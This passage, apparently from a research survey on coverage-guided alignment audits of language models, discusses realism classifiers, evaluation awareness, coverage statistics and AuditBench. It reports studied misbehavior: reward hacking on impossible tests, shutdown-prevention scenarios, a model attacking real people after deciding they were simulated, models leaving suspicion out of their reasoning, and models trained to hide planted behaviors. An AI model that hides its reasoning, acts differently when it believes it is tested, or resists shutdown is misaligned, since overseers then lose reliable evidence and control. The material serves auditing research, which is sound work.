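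A target's suspicion may also register as progress in the search. A target that is unsure whether the manager is real may activate features that no ordinary conversation activates, or search its environment for signs of a simulation. Feature coverage and tool-call coverage would both count this as new. An auditor can limit the problem by reporting coverage both for all audits and for only those with no sign of suspicion.

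Even the second figure would probably be too high, because auditors usually look for suspicion in a target's written reasoning, and a target may not write it down. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. The test doesn't show that models hide suspicion without being told to, but it makes a lack of stated suspicion weaker evidence that a target has none.

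### Making audits harder to recognize

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a realism classifier, a model that reads each of the auditor's turns before the target sees it and sends implausible-looking ones back for a rewrite. It is meant to catch avoidable clues that the scenario is a test, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results or an obviously planted temptation. It has to leave alone clues that the scenario needs, such as the unusual authority given to a target to see whether it will misuse it.

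Anthropic also rewrote many seed instructions to add concrete detail and remove explicit statements that nobody was watching. On Claude models, the classifier and the rewritten seeds together cut evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone cut it by 37.2% and the rewritten seeds alone by 21.7%. Anthropic tuned both changes against verbalized awareness and had no concrete evidence of how much they reduced unverbalized awareness.

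The changes also made some audits less effective. Several models took less initiative, and Anthropic concluded from the transcripts that this was probably because opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more routine material, so some targets missed them. The resulting drop in score would look like better behavior unless the auditor recorded whether the target had reached the opportunity. The rewritten seeds also make some archive cells harder to fill. A scenario for "nobody checks" has to convey the lack of oversight indirectly, for instance with a calendar that shows the whole finance team away.

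Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy. To measure realism, they showed a judge an audit transcript next to a real one and asked it to pick the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly. A rate of 50% would mean the judge was guessing.

They ran 50 audits per version, in five scenarios where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a bug but one of the tests was impossible to pass. The user asked it not to change the tests, so a dishonest model might cheat (known as reward hacking). The real material raised the realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly change the rate of reward hacking. The judge could still spot most audits, so the result doesn't show how the model would act if it were sure the situation was real.

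Adding real material to a scenario helps less when the situation itself is suspicious. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0% even with real material. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the material to the rewritten seed brought it only to 19.3%.

Slater and colleagues found that a codebase can greatly change the target's measured behavior. They gave the auditor one real codebase and ran 20 audits for each auditor-target pair. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, the average reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10 for one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, scores were already below 2 without the codebase, so they had little room to fall.

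They offer two explanations. The codebase may have tied the auditor to a less tempting scenario, or the target may take more care when a task looks real. Only the second would be good news about the target, and the results don't show which is correct. When Slater and colleagues reran the five scenarios from the earlier study with Kissane and colleagues' material, scores fell in three of four pairs. The earlier study's yes-or-no grader found no significant change in the same transcripts, so part of the disagreement between the two studies may come from the grading scale.

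Letting the auditor read transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark had the opposite effect, raising reward-hacking scores for every pair, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase remained when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract, which suggests that a short description of the trick mattered more than examples of the target's behavior. A comparison between guided and unguided searches is therefore fair only if their auditors read the same background material.

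### Continuing from real conversations

Lim and Neo go further and let a real conversation supply most of the scenario. Their continuation audits work like this:

1. A language model reads a recorded coding session and a seed instruction, and picks a natural place to cut the session.
2. The target receives everything before the cut as its own history.
3. The auditor takes over as the user and simulates the tools for up to three exchanges, leading toward the situation in the seed.
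4. The judge reads the whole transcript but scores only what happens after the cut.

The researchers took 100 real sessions from a public collection and continued each with three seeds and three targets, for 900 audits. They compared 90 of these audits with real transcripts. The audits had a realism win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the real sessions they continued and 0.29 for ordinary Petri audits with the same seeds and similar instructions. A scan of all 900 audits found none in which the target stated that it was in a test and five in which it was unsure whether it was. The same scan flagged one of the 100 original sessions.

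These results are the most encouraging of the group, but the win rates come from only ten sessions, and the scan detects suspicion only when the target states it. The recorded sessions came from Claude models and none of the targets was a Claude model, so a target may notice that it didn't write its own history and act differently. The scan didn't check for this.

A coverage-guided auditor could use recorded sessions as its starting corpus. The sessions need sorting first, because a random draw of 100 would have taken about 31 from a single software project. Lim and Neo allowed at most four per project and ended up with sessions from 41 projects.

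### Filtering, scoring or starting from real material

Discarding unrealistic runs is the easiest option for an auditor, but it removes too much. When Kissane and colleagues had their judge compare real conversations with each other, it was most likely to mislabel those with harmful requests as tests, followed by those with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. A strict filter might therefore discard Petri's manic-episode scenario, even though real users have manic episodes.

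A filter should also never remove misbehavior. During one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reproduced the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its victims were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. An auditor can follow this advice by filtering only runs without misbehavior, excluding them from coverage if the target probably recognized the test.

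Making realism part of the search's score keeps borderline scenarios, but it relies on a weak measurement. Agreement on realism among Slater and colleagues' three judges was 0.15 or less, although nearly all of their ratings fell in a narrow range, which makes agreement hard to measure. Adding such a score to a novelty score would mostly add noise. The realism win rate separates transcripts better, but it requires 25 or 30 comparisons per audit and a set of suitable real transcripts. A search that optimizes any of these scores may also produce scenarios that the judge rates highly but that aren't believable. Requiring a minimum level of realism is safer than rewarding it with a bonus, because extra novelty then can't make up for an absurd premise.

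Starting from real transcripts avoids most of these problems where good transcripts exist. Public collections cover coding well, but outside auditors will rarely see private conversations such as a hospital's. Real transcripts also show only how people have used models so far. An auditor relying on them would have been unlikely to anticipate the Hugging Face incident, and a realism classifier might have rejected such a scenario as far-fetched. A developer who starts most audits from real sessions should therefore run some from invented scenarios without a realism requirement, and report those results separately.

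## What coverage figures can show and when to stop

After an audit, a developer can report a coverage figure, such as "78 of 82 possible cells". Coverage of 95% roughly indicates that the average risk across cells is low, but it doesn't indicate how bad the worst case could be, which is usually what a developer most wants to know.

### What a coverage fraction proves

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) studies models that grade each step of a solution to a math problem. It uses MAP-Elites to find edits that make a correct solution wrong but still raise its grade. An edit's severity is how much it raises the grade, on a scale from 0 to 1. The archive has 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds and five sizes of edit.

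A coverage figure for such an archive could count any of three things:

- visited cells, where the search has tried at least one valid edit
- exploited cells, where it has found an edit that works
- repaired cells, where retraining has brought the severity of every possible edit below a small limit ε

In an alignment audit, these would be cells with a valid audit, cells with confirmed misbehavior, and repaired cells, where the target can't do worse than ε. Only the count of repaired cells supports a guarantee, and it is by far the hardest to establish.

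A single visit to a prompt is weak evidence that the model behaves safely there. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

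Shihab and Afrin prove what follows if a fraction ρ of the cells really are repaired. Among the other cells, let U be the worst severity before retraining, and let ζ be the largest increase that retraining caused. Then

share of cells with severity above ε ≤ 1 − ρ

average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)(U + ζ)

worst severity ≤ the larger of ε and U + ζ

The example archive has 82 possible cells. If a developer repairs 78 of them to an ε of 0.02 and knows nothing about the other four, U + ζ could be as high as 1. At most 5% of cells then exceed 0.02, and the average severity is at most about 0.07, but the upper bound on the worst severity is still 1, as it was before any testing.

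A coverage fraction below 1 can't, by itself, guarantee any improvement in the worst case, and no formula can derive such a guarantee from it. If every cell in an archive is equally bad, perfectly repairing all but one leaves the worst case unchanged, whether the archive has ten cells or ten million.

Shihab and Afrin also simulated a grid of 576 cells with known severities. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and they set the severity of every cell it reached to about 0.02.

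| Cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not change the worst case, and at 96% it was still 0.62. The exact numbers depend on where the severe cells happened to be. On another grid, the last cell could have had a severity of 1.

The limit on the average also has a weakness, because it gives every cell equal weight. If the four unrepaired cells in the example account for 30% of real conversations, the limit on average severity across conversations is 0.31, not 0.07. A developer who knows roughly how people use the model should weight each cell by its estimated share of real conversations.

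### Distance and smoothness

A guarantee about the worst case needs more information than a fraction. Suppose an auditor can measure the distance between any two attacks, and that severity never changes by more than L per unit of distance. Let r be the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest audited one. If every audited attack has a severity of at most ε, then

worst severity ≤ ε + L·r

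Any attack lies within r of an audited one, whose severity is at most ε. Over that distance, severity can rise by at most L·r, so no attack can have a severity above ε + L·r. With an ε of 0.02, an L of 2 and an r of 0.1, that limit is 0.22.

When Shihab and Afrin put numbers from a real grading model into this formula, auditing the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells always gave a limit of 0.48, because at least one kind of edit was still missing each time and so r did not shrink. The limit fell to 0.02 only when they audited all 25 cells. The paper explains that these limits aren't guarantees because, among other problems, L was just the steepest change the researchers had observed, and the distance compared cells rather than complete edits.

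Both conditions are much harder to meet with conversations. To know r, an auditor would need a limit on how far any possible conversation could be from the ones it has tried. A grid can't provide that limit, because two conversations in the same cell may have little in common.

Severity also doesn't change smoothly with the wording. Angell and colleagues had a language model generate 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, and estimated how often each version would get a harmful answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 would respond harmfully to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes about once in a million tries. A rewrite asking how such beliefs could be spread "most potently" raised the probability to 19%.

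If these two requests are 0.1 apart on some scale of text distance, L is at least 1.9 for this measure of harm. To keep L·r below 0.02, the audit would then have to test a conversation within about 0.01 of every possible conversation. Choosing a different distance measure doesn't help much, because one that places the two requests far apart lowers L but also spreads out the untested requests like them, which raises r.

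This rewrite was the most harmful of 25, and the study used small models answering single questions without step-by-step reasoning. Most rewrites of most requests presumably matter less. But L has to hold for the worst pair, and the configuration line that listed a message board showed that agents can be just as sensitive. For now, neither condition can be met for conversations, so coverage can't put a bound on how bad the worst conversation is.

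### Counting the types seen once

An easier question for a developer is how likely the next audit is to show something new. Böhme (2018) noticed in *STADS* that ecologists have worked on this problem for decades. Ecologists who catch insects in a rain forest never catch every species, but they can use the number of species caught only once to estimate how many they missed. In software testing, each input is like an insect, and the path it takes through the program is its species.

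The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input shows a new species is

(number of species seen exactly once) / (number of inputs)

The Good-Turing estimator uses the number of species seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next sample will be a new species. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I.J. Good, who used such methods against the German navy's Enigma machine. In an audit, the species could be types of behavior, such as "left out part of a cost" or "asked another agent for help". If 400 audits have shown 12 types exactly once, the chance that the next audit shows a new type is about 12/400, or 3%.

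To see why this works, imagine that each of the 400 audits in turn had come last. It would have shown something new if it was one of the 12 that contain the one-off types, and repeated a known type otherwise. So the last audit shows something new about 3% of the time, and the 401st should do so about as often.

Böhme illustrates the estimate with a week-long AFL run on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million, and the expected wait for the next new path was around 15 minutes.

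A tester who looked only at the time since the last discovery would have concluded the opposite. AFL's latest discovery was 18 minutes old at 12 hours and 31 seconds old at 24 hours. This interval often changed by several orders of magnitude within a minute. An auditor therefore shouldn't decide whether to stop based only on whether the last 30 audits, or the latest one, found anything new.

Many types can remain unseen even when the chance of finding a new one is low. Chao1, another estimator from ecology, estimates the number of unseen types as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ types have appeared once and f₂ have appeared twice. Suppose the 400 audits showed 30 types, including 12 that appeared once and six that appeared twice. The estimate is 144/12 = 12 unseen types, so the audits have found only about 30 of 42. Together, the unseen types have only about a 3% chance of appearing in the next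 audit.

The developer can then estimate how many new types further audits would find. Böhme gives a formula for this, which predicts seven or eight from another 400 audits in the example. Ecologists usually don't extrapolate beyond double the original sample, so 400 more audits is about as far ahead as the developer should predict.

These predictions can be well off. In the libjpeg-turbo run, the estimated total number of paths was about 6,400 after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24 hours. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392. The formula also predicted that coverage of the library's code would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, but coverage jumped to 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the way AFL adapts its search as it runs.

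The estimate also needs adjusting when one audit can show several new types at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which a program's 100th run enters a part of the code that no earlier run reached. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good–Turing estimate rises to 10.21, too high for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. Only three runs do, so the estimate becomes 3%.

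This matters most for feature coverage, where a single strange conversation may activate dozens of new features. In tests on eight programs, Lee and Böhme's method had a typical error one-fifth as large as Good–Turing's. Using Good–Turing to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much testing time as using their method.

Neither version can correct a poor definition of "type". If the labels are so fine that every conversation is unique, the estimate is always 100%. The estimate may also fall to zero while the target is still producing new kinds of false report, if the labels are so coarse that honest and false reports are both labelled "reported the total".

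### When no audit shows a failure

A developer may care about one serious failure, such as sabotage, and have run 1,000 audits without seeing it. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, but it does rule out high rates. By the formula for repeated audits, the largest failure rate p that still leaves a 5% chance of n clean audits satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With 1,000 clean audits, the 95% upper limit on p is 0.3%. At that rate, a model that holds a million similar conversations a day would fail in about 3,000 of them.

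The rule of three is the better tool when the audits have found no failures, because it counts only failures. For 400 clean audits, it gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate, while the Good–Turing estimate of 3% also includes new types of good behavior. Good–Turing is more useful for deciding whether to keep exploring, or for estimating whether other types of failure remain once the audits have found some.

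Both methods assume that audits are independent, but audits that share a seed instruction may not be. Suppose 1,000 audits come from 170 seeds, and the target either always fails on a given seed or never does. Running each seed about six times then adds no information beyond the first run, so the limit is 3/170, or about 1.8%, instead of 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The correct limit is usually between these two figures.

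The judge's mistakes also weaken the limit. If it misses one failure in five, 1,000 apparently clean audits support a limit of about 0.38%. If the developer retrains the target after a failure, the count has to restart, because the earlier audits tested a different model.

### Why guidance breaks the estimates

A guided search violates the assumptions of both estimates because it uses each result to choose what to try next, so the chance of a failure changes as the search goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). Residual risk is the chance that a campaign with no errors so far would find one if it kept going.

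In one study, estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimated the risk that further testing would find a bug in guided campaigns. A tester who stops when the estimate looks acceptable might have needed to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low.

The three-step misbehavior shows how this can happen in an audit. An audit that starts fresh has a 0.1% chance of showing the whole sequence. After 1,000 clean audits, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%. But if the search has just saved a run in which the target took the first two steps, and the next audit resumes from there, that audit has a 10% chance of showing the misbehavior, more than 30 times the limit.

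Guidance can also distort the Good–Turing estimate directly. In the example with 12 one-off types, a sensible search would follow up on those 12 scenarios, since they are the rare ones. If it audits three variants of each scenario and all 12 types appear again, no one-off types are left. The estimate drops from 3% to zero after 36 more audits, although the search has not found any of the unseen types.

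A second problem is that even a perfect estimate would describe the scenarios that the search generates, which differ from those in real use. A search that favors novelty and high scores will generate more scenarios about oil-rig mutinies than about expense reports. The target's failure rate in the search may therefore be far above its rate in ordinary use, or below it if the target's weakness is in bookkeeping.

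### Keeping some audits unguided

The simplest remedy is to reserve part of the budget for audits that the search can't influence. The fifth of the budget suggested earlier for audits without an assigned cell could serve this purpose. Out of 2,000 audits, 1,600 would be guided and 400 unguided:

1. Before the campaign, the developer fixes a source of scenarios and a way to draw from it at random.
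2. The 400 unguided audits use only these draws, whatever the guided search finds.
3. The developer keeps the two sets of results apart, and labels both with the same list of types.
4. After the campaign, the developer checks how many unguided audits show a type that the guided search missed.

Step 4 directly measures how much the guided search missed. If eight of the 400 unguided audits show a type of behavior that none of the 1,600 guided audits showed, about 2% of scenarios from this source lead to behavior that the search missed, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9% to 3.9%. If none do, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75%. Adaptive bias doesn't affect either figure, because the guided search didn't influence the 400 draws.

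What the figures mean depends on the sample's source. A random draw from a seed library supports claims about that library, while one from recorded sessions, continued as in Lim and Neo's audits, comes closer to real use. For an estimate, though, the developer shouldn't copy their limit of four sessions per software project, which makes a corpus more varied but makes heavily used projects look rarer than they are. The sample needs to keep the projects' true proportions, or the developer needs to correct for the difference afterward.

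This reduces the guided search by a fifth, which seems worthwhile if anyone will quote the results as a rate or use them to decide whether the model is ready for release. A developer who only wants a list of failures to fix can reserve less.

### The cost of each new discovery

Adding computing power is less effective at closing the gap than it may appear. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analyzed more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 programs. Doubling the number of machines halves the time a fuzzer takes to find the same known bugs. But finding each additional bug within the same time requires multiplying the number of machines, perhaps doubling it for every new bug. The same pattern held for covering new code.

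This is because the remaining bugs are rarer than the ones already found. Imagine a long list of misbehaviors in which the first appears in 1% of audits, the second in 0.5%, the third in 0.25%, and so on. A thousand audits will find four or five of them on average. Doubling to 2,000 will find about one more, and so will doubling again to 4,000. But finding the first misbehavior again takes only about 100 audits on average, so ten auditors working in parallel can do it in a tenth of the time one would take.

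Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by shortening the timeline of recorded campaigns, as if the same inputs had arrived faster. This assumes that machines can share results instantly, so real costs would be higher. Both fuzzers in the study were coverage-guided, which suggests that guidance doesn't remove the exponential cost, although guided fuzzers may still find more for the same money.

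The same arithmetic is a reason to worry about deployment. If a developer runs 2,000 audits and users then hold two million similar conversations, the users test the model 1,000 times as much as the audits did. That is about ten doublings, enough in this example to reveal around ten misbehaviors that the audits missed. Real misbehaviors won't halve in frequency so neatly, but a developer should still expect users to find some before the auditors do.

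### What a plateau means

Eventually the coverage curve flattens, and the developer has to decide whether to stop. Evidence from software testing suggests that many bugs can remain unfound at that point. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) describes an experiment from *Is Branch Coverage a Good Measure of Testing Effectiveness?* (Wei, Meyer and Oriol, 2010). More than half of the bugs were found in the last two-thirds of the campaign, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

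This happens because reaching a piece of code once doesn't test everything that can go wrong there. Coverage still matters, and in their experiments with ten fuzzers, Böhme and colleagues found that fuzzers discovered more bugs as they covered more code. But fuzzers keep finding bugs after coverage stops increasing. The gap between coverage and bugs found is probably wider for language models, because the same scenario can turn out differently each time.

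A plateau justifies concluding that more audits of the same kind, sorted by the same labels, will seldom show a new type. It doesn't show that the target is safe, or that another auditor would find nothing. The curve may have flattened because the auditor keeps writing the same story in new settings, as rewriting models tend to do. The labels may also be too coarse to record further differences, as when one ordinary run covers all four of the office assistant's tools.

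A plateau is therefore a better reason to change the search than to end the audit. The developer can give the remaining budget to a different auditor model, split a crowded category into finer ones, or rerun the most worrying scenarios many times to look for rare failures. If the new search quickly finds new types of behavior, the old search had reached its limits while there were still behaviors left to find.

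It helps to set the threshold for switching in advance. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues consider a rule that stops a fuzzer when it covers fewer than, say, ten new branches in 15 minutes. An auditor could switch when it expects fewer than one new type per 100 audits, which corresponds to a Good–Turing estimate of 1%. Following up on rare types lowers that estimate artificially, so the auditor should calculate it from unguided audits. The separate decision to stop auditing altogether should depend on the upper limit from the unguided audits and on how much harm a failure could do.

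### Forecasting from the worst cases

The rule of three does not distinguish a scenario in which the target nearly misbehaved from one in which it never would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) captures this difference by measuring the *elicitation probability* of each query in a sample, which is the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behavior. Many queries have a small but nonzero probability, even if no answer so far has shown the behavior.

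Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study floods and other record events, describes how the maximum grows with sample size. Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, and find that −log Q(n) often shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten highest values in the sample and extrapolate it to larger n.

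Suppose a developer measures 1,000 scenarios. The probability that one scenario in 100 exceeds is 0.0006%, and the one that a single scenario in 1,000 exceeds is 0.012%. The natural logarithms of these numbers are about −12 and −9, so the factor is 0.75. Extending the line gives:

| One scenario in | −log Q | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.12% |
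| 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.63% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.80 | 2.2% |

The 1,000 scenarios would probably all have looked safe in ordinary testing. But according to the forecast, the worst of a million scenarios is likely to trigger the behavior about once in 45 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the data were too low 72% of the time. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation, although a model's answers to these may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

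A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to rank highest. Most of the chemical and biological tests also measured the probability of one exact sentence, because that takes little compute, but a model can reveal the same information in many other words.

Measuring the chance of any harmful answer normally takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the target, created by shifting its activations. They then correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 50 times as likely as the real target to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-fiftieth of an answer. On their benchmarks, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the target's weights.

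An auditor would have to adapt the method to long conversations. Measuring 400 scenarios with 100 complete audits each would take 40,000 audits, or about four weeks at one a minute. The auditor could instead save each conversation just before the critical decision and sample only the next reply 100 times. That takes 40,000 replies, about as many as the target writes in 1,300 audits of 30 turns. This measures the chance of misbehavior once a conversation has reached that point, so the developer still has to estimate how often conversations get there.

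These forecasts assume that the sample comes from the same distribution as real use. This rules out scenarios from a guided search, but the unguided share of the budget would be suitable if it draws on real sessions. Jones and colleagues point out that searches which optimize for a failure can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Forecasts, however, can't account for a change in how people use a model.

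## Testing whether coverage guidance helps

A developer who has built a coverage-guided auditor needs to know whether it finds misbehavior that ordinary audits would miss at the same cost. Fuzzing researchers face a similar question whenever they propose a new fuzzer, and many of their answers haven't held up.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) assessed the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in all of them. Its own tests of an existing fuzzer showed that such problems can lead to wrong conclusions. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the 2018 paper's advice, which is to compare a new fuzzer with a relevant baseline, repeat each 24-hour run many times, count bugs instead of relying on coverage alone, and check whether chance could explain the difference.

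Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 63% included no statistical test, and 55% used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment. In 15%, the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether one tool's runs tend to rank above the other's, was applied to five runs or fewer. With three runs per tool, this test can never reach the usual 5% threshold, because even if two tools are equally good, all three runs of one will beat all three runs of the other 10% of the time.

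### Gains that came from something else

Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and couldn't fully support the claims. One was the award-winning paper on DARWIN, a fuzzer that uses an evolutionary algorithm to decide which kinds of mutation to favor. Schloegel's team built a version that chose at random and changed its choice at regular intervals, and found no statistically significant difference in coverage between the two.

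A coverage-guided auditor needs the same check. Unlike a plain auditor, it stores scenarios, returns to them and varies them, in addition to using a coverage signal. Any of these could help even if the signal were useless.

FishFuzz measured every fuzzer's coverage with its own version of each program, which also counted branches in some added error-checking code. This favored FishFuzz, because the other fuzzers had discarded inputs that reached new branches only in that code. On one program, FishFuzz led a rival by 8.44% by this measure but by only 1.69% by a standard one. An auditor would have a similar advantage if its developer judged it by the same signal that guided its search.

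Counting raw alarms can also mislead. The fuzzer MemLock produced far more "unique crashes" than AFL on three programs, but when the reviewers traced the crashes to their causes, they counted three bugs for MemLock and four for AFL.

Even a fair comparison of fuzzers can give a different result when repeated. In *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, Zhang, Malmain and colleagues gathered nine past experiments that had compared the same versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs, usually with about 20 runs each. The ranking stayed the same across all nine experiments for only one program. In one case, the second-best fuzzer came ninth in a repeat of the experiment on another day.

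Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because tiny differences in timing still change which input the fuzzer picks next, and the campaigns then diverge. A guided auditor is probably just as sensitive, since one unusual reply early on can change what it stores and everything it tries afterward. This may be part of why Bhatt and colleagues' search produced anywhere from 0 to 16 findings, depending on the seed. Tests should therefore repeat whole campaigns rather than single audits.

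### Coverage rankings and bug rankings

The most direct way to measure a fuzzer is to count the bugs it finds, but bugs are rare and counting them takes a lot of work. Böhme and colleagues ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 campaigns of 23 hours for each fuzzer and program, which took about 13 years of processor time. The campaigns produced 341,595 bug reports. Software sorted these into 409 groups, which two engineers reduced to 235 distinct bugs. No fuzzer found a bug in seven of the programs.

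Böhme and colleagues found that coverage and bugs correlated very strongly, above 0.9 on average, where 1 is perfect. But this correlation includes measurements from throughout each campaign, and both coverage and bug counts rise the longer a fuzzer runs. Someone choosing between fuzzers needs to know whether the one that covers the most code also finds the most bugs. When the researchers ranked the fuzzers by each measure, the two rankings agreed only moderately, at 0.38 after an hour and 0.49 after a day.

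*In Bugs We Trust?* (2026), by Madadi, Lee and colleagues including Böhme, offered a possible explanation, which was that bug counts are too noisy to agree strongly with anything, including other bug counts. To test this, the team randomly split the programs into two halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured how well the rankings agreed, averaging the results over up to 10,000 splits.

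They did this for two benchmarks. The FuzzBench data came from Böhme and colleagues' experiment, which used naturally occurring bugs. Magma has 138 known bugs, which its creators put back into newer versions of nine programs.

| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| By coverage | By coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| By bugs | By bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| By coverage | By bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

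On FuzzBench, ranking fuzzers by coverage predicted their bug ranking on other programs much better than ranking them by bugs found. This may be because luck often decides whether a fuzzer finds a rare bug, but largely averages out over thousands of branches. On Magma, where bug counts were more reliable, coverage had almost no advantage. Rankings from small benchmarks were much less predictive. When Madadi and colleagues compared bug rankings from two FuzzBench programs at a time, the average agreement was 0.07, so a ranking from one program was nearly useless for predicting the ranking on another.

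### Why this doesn't validate a new signal

Misbehavior in audits is rare too, which makes it hard to compare auditors by how much of it they find. But the evidence for code coverage doesn't justify comparing them by their coverage of tool calls, behavior categories or activations instead. A fuzzer can't trigger a bug in code it never runs, and researchers have compared code coverage with hundreds of real bugs. Even with that evidence, Madadi and colleagues limit their conclusions to C and C++ programs, mostly grey-box fuzzers, and bugs their detectors can catch.

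Coverage signals for models have a weaker link to failures. Tool coverage has some of the same logic, because a target can't email a false total without calling an email tool. But the target may deceive a manager while using only tools, categories and features that honest runs have already covered.

A signal can also be consistent without being useful. Ranking auditors by how many words they write would probably give much the same order on any two sets of targets, because some models are wordier than others. The agreement between the two rankings might match code coverage's 0.84 even if word count had nothing to do with misbehavior.

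A new signal needs the kind of evidence in the last row of the table. A developer could run ten auditors on 20 targets, rank them by coverage on half the targets and by confirmed misbehaviors on the other half, and repeat this for many splits. If coverage predicts the misbehavior ranking at least as well as the number of confirmed misbehaviors on the first half does, it is a reasonable shortcut for comparing auditors.

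That still wouldn't show that guidance improves a search. Tool coverage might be a fair measure of auditors that ignore it but become worthless once an auditor can raise its score by inventing new tool names. To find out whether guidance helps, a developer has to change only the guidance and count misbehaviors.

### AuditBench

Magma's results suggest that counting works better when there are many known failures to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar set of known failures for audits. It contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviors, which include flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation.

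The researchers made the four versions by varying two steps in training. They first planted each behavior by training on either example conversations or documents that describe the behavior. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to admit it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that without the second step, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. The stronger method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

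To compare auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues built an investigator agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model with a planted behavior until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits up to ten guesses about the behavior. A run succeeds if another model judges any guess correct. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Tools | Success rate |
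|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and one of three special prompting methods | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three methods, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |

The special methods were writing the start of the target's reply, having the target write the user's next message, and having it continue plain text. None of them helped much when the agent had to write each prompt itself. The success rate rose by about 17 to 23 points when a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts and returned all of the target's answers to the agent.

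This gain came without any coverage signal, so a guided auditor should have to beat simply asking for variety. The gain may partly reflect a larger budget, though. The 25,000-token limit didn't include the tools' output, so the agents using batches of prompts could see many more of the target's answers.

Petri's transcripts helped the agent identify some behaviors but made it worse at identifying others. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them. But for a behavior involving animal welfare, the transcripts reduced its successes from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Petri's default seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which doesn't match the planted behaviors well. The result of comparing search methods on AuditBench could therefore depend more on the starting seeds than on the search method.

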